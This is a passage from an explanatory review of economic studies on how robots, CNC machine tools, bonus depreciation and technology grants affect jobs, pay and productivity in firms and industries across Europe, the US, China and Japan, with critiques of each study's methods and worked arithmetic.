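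Competition from robots also affected pay at firms without robots. Workers whose jobs robots could not easily do earned about 3 per cent more for each standard deviation increase in this competition, presumably because firms with robots were trying to hire the same people. Replaceable workers' incomes fell by about 4.6 per cent relative to their colleagues'.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found the same pattern among Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Firms that adopted robots were already more productive, and they added jobs while non-adopters lost them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the Spanish results for adopters as very similar in size to their own. French robot buyers also appear to have grown partly by taking business from rivals.

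In Britain, rivals of automating plants seem to have gained jobs. Baksy and colleagues found that total employment at the other plants in an automating plant's industry was about 3 per cent higher four years after a CNC purchase. For robots, the change was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that lower prices may have enlarged the market, suppliers in the same industry may have gained orders, or other plants may have learned from the adopter.

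The size of this effect is hard to believe. The average CNC user has 79 workers, so a 6 per cent gain is about five jobs. If the rest of its industry employs 2,000 people, a 3 per cent gain there is 60 jobs. One plant's purchase would then have created twelve times as many jobs at its rivals as at the plant itself. A more likely explanation is that plants buy machines when their whole industry is about to grow. Baksy and colleagues reply that such growth should have been visible before the purchase, and they see no sign of it. But growth could start at the same time as the purchase, and the gaps between interviews make the timing uncertain.

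They also looked at whole industries, using three cut-offs to pick out years in which the share of an industry's workers employed at plants with the technology rose unusually fast. For robots, industry employment was higher four years later with every cut-off. For CNC tools, the estimates were mostly positive, but only the one with the lowest cut-off was statistically significant. However, the share also rises when plants that already have the technology hire more workers, so an industry can count as having automated even if no plant bought a machine.

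If the British gains are real, foreign rivals may have lost the jobs. British data would not show this.

### Small firms, large firms and badly run firms

Buying automation equipment can have opposite effects on jobs at small and large firms. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm Size and Skill Groups*, studied Portuguese firms between 2004 and 2021 that imported robots, computer-controlled machines, 3D printers and related equipment. After a large purchase, employment at small firms rose by 19 per cent, while total hours at large firms fell by 30 per cent within five years.

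One possible reason is that a workshop with a tiny share of its market faces more elastic demand than a firm that supplies much of it. The bias that arises because growing firms are more likely to automate may also be stronger among small firms, since a small firm that can afford an expensive machine is probably doing well, while large firms buy machines in both good and bad years.

The Portuguese and Dutch results also differ on which workers benefit. In Portugal, low-educated manual workers in routine jobs did better than scientists and engineers, at both small and large firms. Tiedtke argues that firms reorganised production around less skilled workers, who might, for example, load a machine that a skilled machinist once had to guide.

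The effects of automation also vary with management. *Buying robots does not always make factories more productive* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a 2026 study of Chinese manufacturers by Dezhuang Hu and Tang Li. Robots raised total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including machines and workers, by 6.2 per cent on average. The gain was statistically significant only among firms whose management scored above the median. Monitoring, targets and incentives for managers were associated with larger gains, but incentives for other staff made no clear difference. Small firms generally gained less than large ones, except among firms with high management scores.

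A significant result in one half of a sample and an insignificant one in the other does not prove that the halves differ, because the second half may just have noisier data. The more specific findings on monitoring and targets are better evidence that management matters.

The article gives no figures for jobs. But robots that raise output per worker without raising total factor productivity do not lower a factory's costs, so even a good robot can be so-so automation at a badly run firm, cutting jobs without creating any.

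### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Country and years | Investment | Jobs at firms that invested | Jobs at rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baksy and colleagues | UK, 2005–2023 | First CNC tool | +6% | +3% |
| Baksy and colleagues | UK, 2005–2023 | More CNC tools | +9% | +3% |
| Baksy and colleagues | UK, 2015–2023 | First robot | +8% | No clear change |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Netherlands, 2009–2020 | Robots | +4% (hours) | −6% (hours, per standard deviation) |
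| Koch and colleagues | Spain, 1990–2016 | Robots | More | Fewer |
| Bessen and colleagues | Netherlands, 2000–2016 | Automation services | Fewer | – |
| Tiedtke | Portugal, 2004–2021 | Robots and other automation | +19% at small firms, −30% (hours) at large ones | – |

Tiedtke thinks that firm size explains much of the conflict, because some researchers count every firm equally and others give more weight to firms with more workers. Suppose nine firms with 10 workers each grow by 19 per cent and one firm with 1,000 workers shrinks by 30 per cent. The average firm grew by 14 per cent, but the ten firms together lost 26 per cent of their jobs. The first calculation describes what happens to a typical firm, and the second what happens to a typical worker. In Tiedtke's data, hours fell by 17 per cent on average after weighting by size. Tiedtke points out that the study of Dutch automation services,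 which found job losses, also weighted firms by size.

Giving more weight to larger firms cannot be the whole explanation, since Acemoglu and colleagues also did this and still found a gain. The type of investment may also matter. Spending on outside automation services covers software and equipment in offices and shops as well as factories, and much of it may be aimed at cutting costs, whereas a robot or a CNC tool can also let a factory make something new.

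Studies also differ because customs records miss firms that buy robots from a domestic maker or dealer. These firms end up in the comparison group, which makes the measured effect of robots too small, whether it is a gain or a loss. Tiedtke notes that this matters less in Portugal, which makes almost no automation equipment, than in the Netherlands or France. The Dutch study also counts any firm that has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots as an adopter. That is far below the price of a typical factory robot, so some of the 218 adopters may have automated very little, though Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds.

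## What tax breaks and subsidies for machinery did to jobs

Government policy can help separate the effect of machines on jobs from the effect of the growth that leads firms to buy them. Suppose a tax rule makes machines cheaper for paper mills than for logging firms, for reasons unrelated to either industry's prospects. If the paper mills then buy more machines and hire more people, the policy is the likely cause.

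Comparing firms that a tax break or subsidy favours with other firms has limits. The policy changes investment only at firms that buy a machine because of the discount, not at those that would buy it at full price or would not buy it even at a discount, so the result describes firms that were already close to buying. A subsidy also gives firms money, and a firm that is short of cash may spend it on hiring. If the favoured firms take workers or customers from others, the comparison overstates the number of jobs the policy created.

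### How bonus depreciation works

An American firm that buys a machine normally deducts the price from its taxable profit over several years, on a schedule set by the Internal Revenue Service. Since 2001, a rule called bonus depreciation has let firms deduct an extra share in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the firm gets its tax saving sooner, much as if the government had given it an interest-free loan.

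Curtis and colleagues consider a $1,000 computer that a firm normally writes off in equal parts over five years. With a tax rate of 35 per cent and an interest rate of 7 per cent, the deductions save tax worth $307.10 today. With a 50 per cent bonus, the firm deducts $600 in the first year and $100 in each of the next four, which raises the value to $328.55. The extra $21.45 cuts the after-tax cost of the computer by 3.1 per cent. For a machine normally written off over ten years, the same bonus is worth about $43, because it brings forward deductions from further in the future.

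The schedules depend mostly on the industry that uses the equipment, and the IRS has not regularly updated them as technology has changed. Timber-cutting equipment has a five-year schedule, and pulp and paper-making equipment has a seven-year one. Two industries can therefore buy similar machines and get different benefits from the bonus.

### American factories from 2001 to 2011

Curtis and colleagues used confidential census records to follow the same manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of plants whose industries gained most from the bonus with the other two-thirds. Before 2001 the two groups followed parallel trends. The table shows how the favoured plants changed relative to the others.

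| | Change relative to other plants |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment, average after 2001 | +15.8% |
| Stock of equipment and buildings by 2011 | +7.8% |
| Workers by 2011 | +9.5% |
| Production workers by 2011 | +11.5% |
| Other staff by 2011 | +8.1% |
| Sales by 2011 | +7.5% to +8.1% |
| Average pay per worker by 2011 | −2.7% |
| Total factor productivity | No clear change |

The average plant in a similar sample had 165 employees and invested $736,000 a year. For that plant, the estimates imply about 16 more workers and $116,000 more investment a year.

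Average pay fell mainly because hiring at the favoured plants made their workforces younger and raised the shares of women, Black and Hispanic workers, and people with no more than a high-school education, groups that earn less on average. These changes account for 91 per cent of the fall. Once Curtis and colleagues adjusted for them, the effect on pay was close to zero, between a fall of 0.3 and a rise of 1.7 per cent. Supporters of the tax break had promised higher wages as well as jobs, but wages did not rise.

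The 9.5 per cent is the difference in jobs between plants the bonus favoured more and plants it favoured less. US manufacturing lost 5.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2017, so part of that difference is jobs that the favoured plants kept while others were cutting. The less favoured plants also received some bonus, and the comparison leaves out any effect that both groups shared.

Other causes could explain the gap if they favoured the same industries. Curtis and colleagues checked several, including Chinese imports, robots and differences in how much machinery and skilled labour plants used. Controlling for all of these reduced the average job gain over the decade only from 7.9 to 6.9 per cent. The favoured industries also did not behave differently from the others in the 1991 recession. The most persuasive check compares equipment with buildings, which mostly did not qualify for the bonus.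 The favoured plants' stock of equipment grew about three times as much as their stock of buildings, whereas a general boom in their industries should have raised both.

### Scale and substitution

Curtis and colleagues use the Marshall–Hicks rule to separate the scale effect from the substitution effect. A change in the mix of machines and workers swaps one input for another, so it cancels out when the growth of all inputs is averaged by their shares of cost. Whatever growth remains is the scale effect. With cost shares of 20 per cent for capital, 50 per cent for production workers and 30 per cent for other staff, the sum is:

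0.2 × 7.8 + 0.5 × 11.5 + 0.3 × 8.1 ≈ 10 per cent

Production jobs grew by 11.5 per cent, and the scale effect, meaning hiring to produce more output, accounts for close to 90 per cent of the rise. Substitution, which normally reduces jobs, added the rest. Curtis and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of −0.44 between machines and production workers, so plants used more production workers per unit of output when machines became cheaper. The elasticity for other staff is about 0.7, so machines replaced some of them.

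The policy made machines cheaper, yet the plants added proportionally more workers than capital. In the same model, even a factory that always needed one worker per machine would have had to raise its capital by 15.5 per cent, twice the measured increase, to match the other results. Curtis and colleagues take this as evidence that machines and production workers complement each other in modern factories. It could also mean that some of the growth came from something other than cheaper machines, such as higher demand for the plants' products, which would raise all inputs together and look exactly like a scale effect.

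The size of the response raises the same doubt. Curtis and colleagues calculate that the bonus cut the cost of investment by 2.5 per cent on average. If the gap between the favoured plants and the others was that large, and capital made up 20 per cent of costs, the cost of each unit would fall by 0.5 per cent. With their assumed demand elasticity of 3.5, output would then rise by less than 2 per cent. The estimated scale effect is more than five times as large, which would require the cost of using capital to fall by about 14 per cent.

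Curtis and colleagues argue that the early tax saving is worth much more than its interest to a firm that struggles to borrow. Earlier research on the same policy found that investment responded most at small firms and at firms that got cash immediately. But Curtis and colleagues inferred the 14 per cent figure from the growth of the plants and did not measure it separately. If cash was the main channel, the study is also weaker evidence of what machines do to jobs, because firms could have spent the money directly on hiring. In an extended model that allows for this possibility, machines and production workers are still complements.

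### From plants to places

The job gains at the favoured plants probably did not come from taking business from rivals in the same industry. Curtis and colleagues repeated the analysis with total employment in each industry in each state, which includes plants that opened or closed, and found almost the same pattern. If the favoured plants had grown only at the expense of rivals in the same state and industry, the gain would have disappeared from these totals.

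*Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2020) compared counties by how much they gained from bonus depreciation, which depended on how many people worked in the favoured industries. Employment grew more in the counties that gained more, at a cost of about $53,000 per job, but pay per worker did not rise. County totals include jobs in shops and other local businesses, and jobs that move between employers in the same county cancel out. The totals cannot show whether jobs moved from counties that gained less.

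The national effect may be smaller, because a firm that invests can hire from other firms, while a country has only so many workers. Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*, therefore holds the amount of labour fixed when he works out the long-run national effect of a tax change on capital. In that calculation more capital can raise output and wages but, by assumption, not employment. The assumption suits a country where nearly everyone who wants work has it, so it fits the United States less well in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when millions were looking for jobs.

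### Finland's technology grants

Finland ran a programme aimed at new technology, whereas the American rule covers almost any equipment. Between 1994 and 2018, Finland's regional development offices granted €758 million towards machines such as robots, CNC tools and laser cutters, with the European Union usually paying half. A typical grant was €80,000 in cash and covered 15 to 35 per cent of the cost. The firms had 18 employees on average, and most made metal or wood products.

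*Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) compares firms that won a grant with firms that applied and were rejected, so it includes only firms that had planned to invest. The grant offices rejected about 15 per cent of applications, for reasons such as an exhausted budget, a plan to buy second-hand machines, ownership by a large company or unpaid taxes. The same firm could win a grant in one year and be rejected in another.

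Some of these reasons say nothing about a firm's future, but tax debts might. To find close winners and losers, Hirvonen and colleagues used the reports that officials wrote on each application:

1. Software turned each report into a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words.
2. A statistical model learned from these numbers how likely each firm was to win.
3. The researchers adjusted for that likelihood, so that they were comparing winners and losers whose reports read alike.

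Firms that won a subsidy invested about €100,000 more in machinery than losers, roughly a year's normal spending, and employed 23 per cent more people in the five years after the application. The estimate was the same with or without the adjustment for the reports, and 22 per cent when the researchers compared winners with similar firms that had never applied. Employment at winners and losers had moved in parallel before the application. The main analysis covers only firms that existed for at least five years before and after the application, but the results held when the researchers included the others.

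The winners' shares of university-educated staff and production workers did not change, nor did their workers' average length of schooling. Revenue rose by about 30 per cent, so sales per worker hardly changed. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has conditionally accepted the study, according to *Tutkijaesittely Aapo Stenhammar* (2026), a profile of one of the three economists by the Finnish research institute Labore.

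The grants funded a good deal of investment that would have happened anyway. A grant of €80,000 that covers at most 35 per cent of the cost implies a project of at least €229,000. *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) reports total extra investment of about €130,000, so at least two-fifths of the average project did not depend on the grant. The same presentation shows that winners' profits rose by roughly the amount of the subsidy, though their profit margins stayed the same.

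The piston maker described earlier is one of these firms. Its robot arm took over some tasks, but the firm bought the equipment to expand. Prices at other winners fit this pattern, rising by 31 per cent in a survey that covered 217 firms. If a firm's revenue and prices both rise by about 30 per cent, it is selling about the same number of units, each worth more. Making them took more workers, so labour per unit went up.

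Firms' stated reasons for investing are more mixed than the 2022 version of the study suggested when it classed 91 per cent of projects as "product" projects. The 2025 version counts each motive separately, and an application can mention several. Expansion appears in 74 per cent of applications, productivity in 52 per cent, new products in 31 per cent, better quality in 30 per cent and the workforce in only 14 per cent. Half the firms therefore expected to produce more efficiently as well as to grow, though the data show no productivity gain afterwards.

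Hirvonen and colleagues studied firms that make small batches of specialised goods, and they warn that their findings may not apply to cement, steel or high-volume assembly, where a firm's survival depends on its costs. About 90 per cent of Finnish manufacturing workers are in industries that make specialised goods, so the warning affects little of Finnish manufacturing, though it matters much more for car assembly plants.

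### What a job cost

In Finland a €100,000 grant led to about 2.3 more jobs over five years, or €43,000 ($49,000) per job. Hirvonen and colleagues compare this with earlier estimates for other programmes.

| Programme | Public cost per job |
|---|---|
| British investment subsidies | $27,000 |
| Capital subsidies in the poorest Italian regions, two studies | $43,000 and $68,000 |
| Finnish technology grants | $49,000 |
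| US bonus depreciation, counties | $53,000 |
| US Empowerment Zones, which support poor districts | $63,000 |

The Finnish figure does not fit easily with the 23 per cent rise in employment. For a firm with 18 employees, 23 per cent is about four jobs, but a typical grant created about two. One likely reason is that the percentage gives small and large firms equal weight, so it overstates the total number of jobs if small firms grew faster.

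*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen, 2019) found that the effect of the British subsidies also differed by firm size. European rules decide which areas may offer the subsidies and how generous they can be, and these rules changed for reasons unrelated to any one firm. Where the maximum subsidy rose by 10 percentage points, manufacturing employment rose by about 10 per cent. All of the increase came from small firms. Large firms took the money and did not expand, so the results of a programme for small firms, like Finland's, are a poor guide to what a subsidy for a large manufacturer would achieve.

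The cost of a tax break also depends on how one counts it. On the $1,000 computer, the US Treasury collects $140 less tax in the first year and $35 more in each of the next four, so its lasting loss is the $21 of interest. Counting only the first year gives a cost more than six times as high as counting the whole period. How long the jobs last matters as much. A $49,000 job costs $4,900 a year if it lasts ten years and $24,500 a year if it lasts two.

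### Labour-saving machines or ordinary equipment

The American tax break mostly paid for ordinary equipment. Robots made up less than 0.3 per cent of equipment investment worldwide in the years Curtis and colleagues studied, according to research they cite by Efraim Benmelech and Michal Zator. A truck or barge that qualifies for the tax break still needs a driver or crew. The results therefore describe the average effect of making equipment cheaper, which can hide job losses from the small share of equipment that replaces people.

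Two findings suggest that such losses were not large, at least before 2011. Industries adopting more robots gained more jobs from the bonus than others did. Plants also invested more in response to the bonus where labour was cheap: in states with weaker unions, plants with few union members and places where a few employers dominated the job market. If plants had mainly been using the bonus to replace workers, the response would probably have been strongest where workers were expensive. Unionised plants differ from others in many ways, though, so this evidence is indirect.

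In Finland, a machine's purpose seems to have mattered more than its type. Employment rose by similar amounts whether firms bought automated machines, such as robots, or manually operated ones. But in the 2022 version, job gains were smaller and the workforce became slightly more educated when projects aimed only to make existing products more efficiently. In the later version, firms that aimed to automate also wanted more skilled staff. These groups are small, so the estimates are rough.

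Software may affect the workforce differently from machinery. Finnish firms that spent more on computers and software already had more educated workers, and industries that spent more on them increased their share of skilled staff. Spending on machinery had little such link. Hirvonen and colleagues present these findings as correlations, not as proof that software caused the change.

Factories may also buy machines without hiring engineers because the engineers work for other companies. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) suggest in *Integrators* that firms often do not employ the people whose skills the new machines most require. If an outside company designs and installs a robot cell, the engineers appear in that company's records. The investment creates skilled work, but the factory's skill mix stays the same, and a study of factories alone misses those jobs.

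### Taxing or subsidising automation

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States subsidises automation too much. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is more than 25 per cent, while the rate on equipment and software fell to about 5 per cent after a 2017 tax law. Bonus depreciation is the main reason for the gap.

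Suppose a firm pays $100 for a worker to do a task, of which $30 is tax and $70 reaches the worker. A machine could do the task for $85, with almost no tax, so the firm saves $15 by buying it. But if the worker's time is worth $70, the country spends $85 on a so-so technology to do what the worker could have done for $70, and loses the $30 of tax. Without the tax difference, the firm would have kept the worker. In the model that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo use, better-balanced taxes on capital and labour would raise US employment by about 4 per cent.

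That conclusion depends on machines and workers being close substitutes. Curtis and colleagues reply that their evidence shows the opposite for equipment as a whole, and that the tax treatment of capital has therefore not made demand for labour too low. Their evidence is strong against the idea that cheaper equipment in general destroys factory jobs. It is weaker against the claim that cheaper equipment replaces workers in tasks where a worker and a machine cost nearly the same, because a study of all equipment provides little information about those tasks. Tax breaks could add jobs through investment in trucks, presses and machine tools while shifting a few tasks from people to machines.

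Congress has since made the tax break more generous. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full price of equipment immediately through 2022, after which the deductible share fell each year, to 40 per cent at the start of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored the full deduction for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. It also extended the full deduction to some new factory buildings, which had mostly not qualified before.

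The new rule is less valuable than the change from 50 to 100 per cent suggests, because a deduction is worth less when the tax rate is lower. The corporate rate has been 21 per cent since 2018, down from 35 per cent in the period Curtis and colleagues studied. For the $1,000 computer, full deduction now cuts the after-tax cost by about 3.2 per cent compared with no bonus, almost the same as the 3.1 per cent from a half bonus at the old rate. Compared with the 40 per cent bonus that applied just before, the saving is about 1.9 per cent. The rule is also permanent, so firms have no reason to rush purchases to meet a deadline.

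An incentive of similar size today may not produce the job gains of 2001 to 2011, because firms now buy different equipment. The number of industrial robots in use has more than doubled in seven years, and servers for AI systems qualify for the same deduction as lathes. If a larger share of the subsidised equipment now does work that people used to do, the substitution effect could be larger than in 2011.

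A government could try to keep the tax break for ordinary equipment and withdraw it for machines that replace workers, but tax officials would then have to tell the two apart. The Finnish piston maker's robot arm would belong in both groups. The invoice for a CNC tool doesn't show whether a factory will use it to cut an existing part with fewer machinists or a new part with more of them.

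## Whether the gains hold across a whole industry

Firms that automate often take customers from their rivals, so economists can tell whether automation adds jobs overall only by counting jobs across the whole industry. As in studies of single firms, they also need cases where firms bought machines for reasons unrelated to expected sales.

### Machines from abroad

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, found such a reason in French records for 1995 to 2017. French manufacturers import many of their machines and seldom change where they buy them. Those that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main foreign supplier for an average of 13. So if German machine tools improve, French firms that already buy German machines benefit more than those that buy Italian ones.

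A study based on such differences uses a shift-share design. The shift is an outside change, here the success of each foreign source of machines, and the share is how much each firm relied on that source beforehand.

Suppose two French firms make metal parts. In the late 1990s firm A bought 80 per cent of its imported machines from Germany and 20 per cent from Italy, and firm B did the reverse. Over the next decade other European countries raised their purchases of German machines from €100 million to €150 million and cut their purchases of Italian ones from €150 million to €100 million. Aghion and colleagues divide each change by the sum of the two amounts, which gives +0.2 for Germany and −0.2 for Italy. Firm A's exposure is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2, or +0.12, and firm B's is −0.12. If firm A's machinery then grows by 10 per cent relative to firm B's, and its workforce by 3.7 per cent, the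 elasticity of employment with respect to machinery is 0.37.

The actual calculation covers 149 supplier countries and 185 types of automation equipment, including robots, CNC tools and automatic conveyors. It leaves out France's own purchases, which would partly reflect French firms' plans. Nobody records machine prices adjusted for quality, so Aghion and colleagues treat a supplier's rising sales as a sign that its machines have become better or cheaper. They also remove each supplier country's overall growth, so a general boom in German exports does not count. The outcome they measure is the change in the value of all industrial equipment on firms' books, excluding vehicles and computers.

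The table gives their main estimates of what happens when machinery grows by 10 per cent over five years, between 2001 and 2015.

| | At the firm | Across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +3.7% | +9.3% |
| Jobs, counting only firms that existed throughout | – | +5.9% |
| Sales | +3.7% | +9.8% |
| Hourly pay | No clear change | No clear change |
| Labour share of value added | −2.9% | No clear change |

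A fall of 2.9 per cent would reduce a labour share of 60 per cent to about 58.3 per cent. The firms' sales and jobs grew at the same rate, but value added per worker rose by 2 to 3 per cent, so they spent less on bought-in materials and services for each euro of sales. Some of the new jobs may therefore have replaced work that suppliers used to do.

At the firm level, correcting for growing firms makes little difference. The simple correlation between machinery and jobs is 0.41, and the shift-share design gives 0.37. Aghion and colleagues suggest that two errors cancel out, because some firms automate when demand rises and others when competition gets tougher. Across industries, the correction raises the estimate from 0.65 to 0.93.

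The industry figure is higher than the firm figure, which is surprising because it should be lower if firms take customers from one another. Aghion and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable, but if the estimates are independent, the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. More than half of the gap disappears when the industry total includes only firms that existed throughout the period. A new factory adds machines and workers at the same time, so part of the industry figure of 0.93 probably reflects industries building new factories rather than automating existing ones.

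### The effect on French rivals

Aghion and colleagues also measured employment at each firm's domestic competitors. In most versions of the estimate, 10 per cent more machinery at one firm went with 0.1 per cent fewer jobs at its competitors. Competitors employ many more people than the firm does, so even this small percentage can outweigh the firm's gain. If a firm with 100 workers adds 10 per cent more machinery and its competitors employ 10,000, the firm gains about 4 jobs and the competitors lose 10.

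Such losses would contradict the rise in industry employment, but the calculation itself may account for part of the 0.1 per cent. It compares firms within the same broad industry and period, and counts all other firms in the industry as competitors. If one firm grows faster than its industry, the rest must have grown more slowly than the industry as a whole. The competitors' figure is therefore weak evidence of business stealing, and industry totals are the better test.

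Those totals have a weakness too, because rising demand could produce the same pattern. If Europeans buy more packaged food, Italian and French food makers will buy more Dutch packing machines and hire more workers, even if the machines are no better than before. To check for this, Aghion and colleagues looked at the previous five years and found no clear sign that the more exposed firms and industries had already grown faster. For industries, though, the estimate of this earlier growth is 0.38, and its margin of error includes both zero and the main result of 0.93, so the check could have missed a boom large enough to explain the whole gain.

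### Jobs taken from other countries

An industry can gain jobs when its firms take business from rivals abroad. To test this, Aghion and colleagues grouped 255 narrow industries, such as metal structures or plastic sheets, by the share of French consumption that is imported. They compared changes in machinery and jobs between 1996 and 2017.

| Extra jobs or sales for 10 per cent more machinery | Industries with more import competition | Industries with less import competition |
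|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the firm | +3.2% | +3.3% |
| Jobs in the whole industry | +4.0% | +1.7% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Sales of the whole industry | +5.1% | +1.9% (not clearly different from zero) |

Firms that invested grew equally in industries open to imports and in sheltered ones, but industry employment clearly rose only where imports were important. One would expect this if firms in sheltered industries mostly took customers from other French firms, while firms in open industries also took them from foreign ones.

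Prices support this explanation. When an industry's machinery grew by 10 per cent, its producer prices fell by 1 to 2 per cent. Sales in euros rise by the fall in price multiplied by the demand elasticity minus 1. The estimates with the full set of controls show a price fall of 1.8 per cent and a sales gain of 8 per cent, which imply an elasticity of about 5.5. Aghion and colleagues give 6.25 because they use the estimate for jobs instead of the one for sales, but the correction does not change their argument. Earlier research finds an elasticity of about 4 to 7.5 between different countries' versions of the same product, and close to 1 between different industries' products. French industries could therefore gain this many sales from foreign competitors by lowering prices, but hardly from other French industries.

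Even an elasticity of 5.5 would not create jobs in every case. In the earlier example, where machines take over a tenth of the workers' tasks and do them 30 per cent more cheaply, employment rises only if the elasticity exceeds 5.6. French industries gained jobs, so much of the new equipment must have cut the cost of the tasks it took over by more than 30 per cent, or done something other than replace workers.

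The evidence for the split between open and sheltered industries is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimates are simple correlations that don't use the shift-share design. The gap between 4.0 and 1.7 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the two groups may not differ. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the main design, which identifies improved machines by what other European countries bought. If Italian firms bought the same improved machines as their French rivals, the French firms had little advantage over them. Any customers the French firms gained would have had to come from firms outside Europe, or from European firms that used other suppliers.

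Aghion and colleagues did not count jobs abroad. They warn that a country that restricts automation while others do not may lose jobs to foreign competitors, which their evidence makes plausible. But countries cannot all gain jobs at one another's expense. If they all automated at the same pace, each would be more like the sheltered French industries, where employment changed little. Industry totals also leave out local effects. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Jaravel, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) examines these for France.

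### Early and late adopters in Europe

Robots may affect employment differently once an industry is used to them. *Robots, ICT and employment* (Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements study, tests this with data from 1995 to 2020 on 301 country-sector pairs in 20 European countries, such as Italian machinery makers or Polish food producers. For each pair, the study compares employment growth over the 25 years with the rise in robots per 100 employees. It also measures investment in information and communication technology (ICT) as a share of the sector's fixed assets.

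On average, there was no clear link between robots and jobs in the sample. A pattern appeared only after separating sectors that had robots in 1995 from those that had none, and then accounting for ICT investment. The table shows the change in yearly employment growth associated with a large rise in robot use, defined as one standard deviation. Low and high ICT investment are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the sample.

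| | Low ICT investment | High ICT investment |
|---|---|---|
| No robots in 1995 | Just under +0.2 percentage points | +0.4 percentage points |
| Some robots in 1995 | +0.8 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |

Among sectors that already had robots, adding more went with higher employment when ICT investment was below 0.5 per cent of fixed assets, as it was in about two-thirds of the sample. Adding robots went with clearly lower employment only when ICT investment was above 1.4 per cent of fixed assets.

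These figures describe very large changes. The published coefficients imply that one standard deviation is about 4 extra robots per 100 employees in sectors that began without robots, and about 16 in sectors that began with them. Nine-tenths of the pairs added fewer than 4. In sectors that already had robots, one extra robot per 100 employees went with about 1.2 per cent more jobs over the 25 years if ICT investment was low, and about 0.7 per cent fewer if it was high.

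Bosone and colleagues suggest that a sector's first robots create work because firms need new skills to use them, while later robots replace people more easily because the workforce already knows the technology. British plant records fit this poorly, since plants there gained more jobs from later purchases of CNC tools than from the first. Both findings could be true if the plants making later purchases took work from others in the same sector.

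### What 301 pairs can show

The study by Bosone and colleagues has no equivalent of the French machine suppliers, so it cannot show whether robots changed employment or growing sectors bought robots. It also has only one observation for each country-sector pair over the whole 25 years, so it cannot show which came first. Because the study compares each pair with other sectors in the same country and with the same sector in other countries, a national recession or a Europe-wide decline in textiles would not distort the result, but a boom in one country's car industry could.

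The finding of job losses is based on few pairs. Only about 15 of the 301 invested more than 1.4 per cent in ICT, and more than three-quarters of all pairs had no robots in 1995. Few pairs can have had both robots at the start and very high ICT investment, so one or two unusual sectors could strongly influence the result. The pattern still held when Bosone and colleagues started the data in 2000 and when they adjusted for trade.

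The 1995 robot counts may also be less reliable than they look. The data show no robots in rubber and plastics that year in any of the countries, yet that sector had one of the largest increases afterwards. Suppliers may have recorded some early robots under other sectors, so some sectors that seem to have started with none may already have been using them.

Mammadov (2026), a working paper subtitled *Skill Requirements and Employment in EU*, reached a more negative conclusion using data on 32 European countries and 18 industries from 1994 to 2019. Higher robot density was associated with fewer routine jobs, though less so in industries where more of the work is suited to AI. This weaker association seems to conflict with the finding that robots combined with heavy ICT investment were associated with job losses, but Mammadov's AI measure reflects the kind of tasks an industry does, not how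 much it spent on technology.

Mammadov's measure of robots may also make the result look worse. Robot density rises when an industry loses workers, even if it buys no robots, so a comparison will tend to link more robots with fewer jobs. Bosone and colleagues also used a ratio, but found the same overall pattern when they used the change in the number of robots instead.

### Seventeen countries and no clear loss

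*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), the best-known industry study, covers 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Most of the industries are in manufacturing, but they also include agriculture and utilities. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with the effect of growth, Graetz and Michaels predicted each industry's robot use from how well its tasks suited robots. For example, an industry with a lot of welding had more reason to buy robots than one with little.

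"Robots at Work" (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which raises output per hour by about 5 per cent over 14 years. Robots also lowered the prices of the goods produced. The paper found no significant fall in total employment, though the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

If employment did not change, robots must also have raised output by about 5 per cent. But "no significant fall" means only that the estimated change was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a loss of 1 or 2 per cent could be hard to detect in data on so few industries. The method also assumes that industries with many tasks suited to robots did not differ in other ways that affected jobs, but those industries may also have been easier to move to low-wage countries.

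### Falling robot prices in Japan

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) covers a longer period, 1978 to 2017 in Japan, and reports one of the most positive results. It uses the prices of different kinds of robot. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, car makers, which do a lot of welding, bought robots faster than makers of electrical machinery, which do more assembly. The design is much like the French one, with the price of each kind of robot as the shift and the industry's mix of tasks as the share.

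Lower robot prices increased both the number of robots and employment, and Adachi and colleagues attribute the extra jobs to higher productivity and greater output. According to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, the 2020 version of the study found that a 1 per cent increase in robots due to lower prices went with 0.28 per cent more jobs.

That effect seems too large to come from cheaper robots alone. Suppose robots make up 2 per cent of an industry's costs. A 10 per cent fall in their price lowers the cost of each unit by 0.2 per cent. If firms respond by using 10 per cent more robots, that effect implies a 2.8 per cent rise in employment. For that to happen, sales would have to rise by at least 14 times the percentage fall in cost, about double the highest estimate for products that compete internationally. One possible explanation is that robots improved in ways that the recorded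 prices missed, so the true price fell much further. Another is that growth in the car industry caused the price fall. Japan makes its own robots, and large orders from car makers may have let robot makers produce welding robots more cheaply.

### Trade, timing and what counts as automation

The industry estimates in the table are not directly comparable, because 10 per cent more machinery costs far more than 10 per cent more robots.

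| Study | Countries and years | What grew | Jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | France, 1995–2017 | All industrial equipment | More, mainly where imports compete |
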